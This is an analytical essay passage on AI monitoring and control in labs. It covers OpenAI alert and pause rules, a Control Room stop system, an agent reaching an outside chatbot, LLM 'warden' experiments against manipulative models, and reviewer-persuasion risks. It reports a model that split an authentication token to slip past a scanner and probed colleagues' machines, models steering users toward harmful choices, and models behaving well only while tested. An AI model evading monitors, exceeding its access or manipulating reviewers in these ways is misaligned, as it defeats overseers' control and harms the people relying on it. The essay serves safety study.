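In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitored, though this varied a good deal between tasks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't work out the full cost. The August rules required monitoring of training and evaluations that used tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol, and of all tool use by the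 stronger Astra. By November OpenAI had expanded monitoring to all internal tool use by its frontier models and most other uses, 日本時事新聞 reports.

OpenAI also set time limits. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing by default is sensible when most alarms are false, because a busy team would otherwise be tempted to let doubtful activity continue until somebody proved it harmful.

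The incident of 20 September tested the human part of this arrangement. During a training task, an agent sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured service for looking up internet addresses. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job did not stop until 2.5 hours had passed. A model writing 50 words a second could produce 450,000 words in that time. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the staff far exceeded the limit.

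OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. Output also stops if Control Room fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide. OpenAI has automated the decision for one kind of alarm, so a training job stops if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

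Halting a model within 35 seconds is fast for a training run but slow for a conversation, because an engineer can read about 140 words in that time and finish a 50-word reply in less than 13 seconds. Stopping the model after she has read a persuasive answer doesn't protect her from it, so the monitor has to finish checking the answer before she sees it. She would barely notice a wait of a minute or two before an answer about network access, but she would resent it on every question about a typing error.

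### Steps that look harmless one at a time

A monitor can read every message and still miss what the messages do together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them while its program was running, so the whole string never passed through the scanner.

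After incidents like this, OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows the entire sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and the company judged all the misses to be low severity. In one of them, a model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter those of other employees.

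OpenAI gave no detection rate, and a replayed model does not always repeat what it did the first time. So the test supports watching whole sequences but doesn't provide a value of d for the formula. The same approach could help against steering. A monitor that checks one list of repairs may find nothing wrong, but one that checks fifty lists might detect that the option giving the model more access always comes first.

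### When the reasoning stops being written down

The model that split the token wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. Such explicit statements make monitoring much easier, but models may not keep making them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's researchers have become more worried that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models improve, because models will do more of their thinking without writing it out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

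Monitors that read internal activity are meant to fill this gap. Anthropic already runs some in production, using tools that translate a model's activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That caution seems right. A translation may show a plan that the model never wrote down, but it can also be wrong, and there is no written record to check it against.

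Measuring how well a whole monitoring system works is also hard. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that it had run simulated attacks against one key component of its monitoring, not the full system. The full system could perform better than that component if another stage catches what it misses, or worse if a later stage dismisses its correct alarms. Even reading every output will not reveal covert content if the wording matches the model's normal habits.

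### A second model that warns the reader

OpenAI's list of suspicious behaviours covers theft and sabotage, but not persuading an employee with a bad argument. *LLM Wardens* (May 2026) tested a monitor for this kind of persuasion. A language model called a warden read a conversation between a person and an AI system. After each message from the system, the warden either sent the person a private warning with advice or sent nothing. It could not see the system's hidden reasoning, block its messages or make the decision for the person.

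The researchers recruited 120 people online and gave each of them four decisions to discuss with an AI system. In two of the discussions, chosen at random, the system had a hidden goal and tried to steer the person toward it, and in the other two it just helped. Some participants had a warden throughout and the others never did. The manipulative system was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither model was specially trained for its role.

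Without a warden, 65.4% of people's choices were the ones the manipulative system was steering them toward, compared with 30.4% with a warden.

| Decision | Hidden goal of the manipulative system | Reduction with a warden (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Investing in one of three funds | A worse fund with a high broker fee | 45 |
| Giving a coding assistant access to files | Permission to read and change the whole home directory | 39 |
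| Choosing a strategy to present to a board | The bold option, despite a probably lower payoff | 38 |
| Hiring one of two candidates | The weaker candidate | 19 |

The reduction for hiring was not statistically significant. With two manipulative conversations per person spread over four decisions, each figure compares roughly 30 conversations with 30 others, so the differences between decisions are uncertain. The 65.4% also includes people who would have made the same choice anyway, because the researchers counted every decision that matched the hidden goal. The manipulation itself therefore accounts for less than 65.4%, though this does not weaken the comparison between people with and without a warden.

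Of these experiments, the one on file access comes closest to a choice an operator would face. A coding assistant asked for much wider permission than its job required, and participants could grant or refuse it. But they were online volunteers building an imaginary website, and no real files were at risk.

### The price of a cautious warden

Warnings also made people less likely to follow good advice. When the AI system was honest, the warden reduced the share of people who made the right choice by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, it often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths as steering. In the investment task, it encouraged some people's worries about the worst case and flagged sensible advice about average returns as possible manipulation.

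People with a warden were less willing to share a folder that the honest assistant had good reason to see. This drawback was smaller than it looks from the numbers, because they usually offered something narrower, such as uploading particular files or pasting in the relevant text, which a careful operator should do anyway. In the board task, the warden moved people towards the better choice when the system was honest.

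Whether a warden is worth using depends on how common manipulation is. It prevents 35 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and spoils 8.6 good ones per 100 honest conversations. If a successful manipulation and a spoiled good decision are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about one conversation in five is manipulative. If one in 1,000 is, a successful manipulation has to be about 245 times as harmful as a spoiled good decision to justify using the warden. A laboratory should therefore use a warden for questions about access, since connecting an unsafe model to the network could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary delay, and leave it off for routine work such as naming variables, where poor advice could not do that much harm.

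### Wardens weaker than the model they watch

A warden would be of little use against future models if it had to be as capable as they are. To test whether weaker wardens work, the researchers replaced the human participants with language models and ran conversations across 14 kinds of decision and seven model families. Without a warden, the manipulative model achieved its goal in 34.7% of conversations. A warden from the weakest tier in the same family cut this to 13.5%, a middle one to 12.8%, and one as capable as the manipulator to 10.8%. The strongest wardens were significantly better than the weakest, but even the weakest provided most of the benefit.

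A separate comparison tested the weakest models from each family as wardens against the most effective manipulators. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, was one of the two that best balanced protecting the reader with avoiding false warnings. Instructing the simulated reader to be sceptical also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better. Wardens lowered the success of honest advice by 14.8 percentage points here, more than they did with people.

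Each language model used to simulate readers made much the same choice every time, and the researchers found that no single model predicted human decisions well. Averaging over several models brought the results closer to human decisions, but many differences remained.

The warden has not yet been tested against a model that has practised evading it. The manipulative models had ordinary training and an instruction to pursue a goal, and they never saw the warden's private messages. With practice, a model might learn to write messages that seem innocent to a warden, as the token-splitting model learned to get past a scanner. The human experiment also doesn't show why the warden worked. People may have responded to its specific advice, to the alarm itself, or to knowing that something was watching. The simulations suggest that the advice mattered, but if the other explanations are right, people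 could stop responding once the novelty wore off.

Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, though they had little experience with similar systems. That trust is useful when the warden is right, but it also makes it easier for the warden to steer the reader when its judgement is bad or the other model has misled it.

### Reviewers can be persuaded too

Reviewers have to read an output to inspect it, so the output can influence their judgment. Training on their approval rewards a model for good answers, but also for bad answers that look good. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 answers wrong. Reviewers approve all 70 correct answers and catch 80% of the wrong ones, so they approve 76. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing and reviewers catch only half of them, approvals rise to 85. The developers see a better score even though the model makes as many mistakes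 as before.

In the example where reviewers read 1% of messages, the same fall in the detection rate d from 80% to 50% cuts the chance of catching at least one of 100 bad messages from 55% to 39%. Staff still using the old detection rate would think the chance was 55%.

Training that made Hackenburg and colleagues' models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned through training to report false bookings. Neither experiment used professional reviewers with time to check, so they show that the problem can occur, but not how large it would be in a laboratory.

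Even someone whose job is to test a model can come to believe it is a person. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a 2022 essay, describes how Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer testing the company's LaMDA model, came to see it as "a sweet kid". He disclosed confidential information about it and invited a lawyer to represent it, and Google fired him. The essay treats this as an accident, not a plan by LaMDA. This is a single, unusual case, but the model was far weaker than those of 2026.

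### Does every inspection tool add a channel?

The essay argues that each new inspection tool or researcher gives a boxed model another way to influence people. A tool that displays a model's internal activity lets researchers learn about the model, but it also shows them more material that the model has shaped. The essay concludes that once a model is capable enough, a laboratory should remove tools and reviewers unless they produce a lot of information relative to the risk they add.

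It therefore recommends starting with the tests from which researchers learn the most per bit. An automated test that returns a whole-number percentage gives them at most 6.7 bits. If the model passes, they can move on to experiments that produce more output, then to coarse tools for inspecting its goals, and then to finer ones for detecting deception. If it fails at any stage, they retrain or abandon it without reading more.

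A low-bandwidth test that reports only a percentage protects researchers from persuasion, because a percentage can't contain an argument. The result may still be false, since a model that recognises the test can behave well until it is over. In its training guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track this behaviour, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Finding out whether the model recognised the test may require the detailed inspection that the essay proposes to postpone.

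The essay also concedes that counting bits is a rough guide, because people judge the same material better when they have time to think. Its case against additional reviewers needs further qualification, because the danger depends on what a reviewer can do. Suppose each reviewer has a 2% chance of giving in to a model's request for network access and a 20% chance of failing to notice that the request is dangerous. If any reviewer can grant access alone, going from one reviewer to three raises the chance of a mistaken grant from 2% to 5.9%. If reviewers can only raise an alarm, the same change cuts the chance that nobody objects from 20% to 0.8%. Both calculations assume that the reviewers judge independently.

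### Separating those who read from those who grant permissions

A laboratory can assign different people to read the model's outputs and to change its permissions. An engineer who works with the model may request server access for it. A colleague who has not followed the conversation then decides, using a short form that lists the server, duration, purpose and supporting tests. The form does not include the model's own explanation.

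The engineer can still be wrong, and she can pass on the model's argument in her own words. A second person should therefore examine the same evidence and look for reasons to refuse. That person has to read some of the model's output, but has no power to approve and gains nothing from approval.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes something similar for decisions about training. It gives early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about a system's risks. As 卜 describes the guidelines, another staff member looks for holes in the team's case, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if a priority alert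 goes unanswered for too long.

When a model's output may have misled people, giving each leader a veto is better than a majority vote because one sceptic can stop the run. If three leaders each had a 20% chance of wrongly approving, and their mistakes were independent, all three would do so 0.8% of the time, while a majority would do so about 10% of the time. But the leaders read the same safety case, so their mistakes will probably overlap, making the real figure higher than 0.8%. The dissent report helps by giving the leaders a second account to compare with the first. The guidelines also call for unalterable records of agents' interactions, and for auditors to have enough access to check the case against the evidence.

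These rules cover a few large decisions, and OpenAI handles smaller ones differently. When its monitor pauses a long session, the person using the model reviews what happened and can tell it to continue. Employees who use the company's coding assistant also generally have to turn on an automatic review that sends risky-looking actions back to them. Leaving these decisions to the user is practical because most alarms are false and the user knows the task best. But the user has also spent the day reading the model's explanations and wants the work finished, so she is the person most likely to accept another explanation.

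For an ordinary command, that may be an acceptable risk. When the paused action would give the model new permissions, a colleague should decide whether to resume. The 2022 essay recommends collective decisions and time delays for important choices, and the two work well together because if a request waits overnight, the colleague has time to run a test and the engineer has a chance to change her mind. Waiting would slow the laboratory somewhat, so staff would need to agree which permissions justify the delay before an engineer is facing a deadline and a model is giving her a good reason to hurry.
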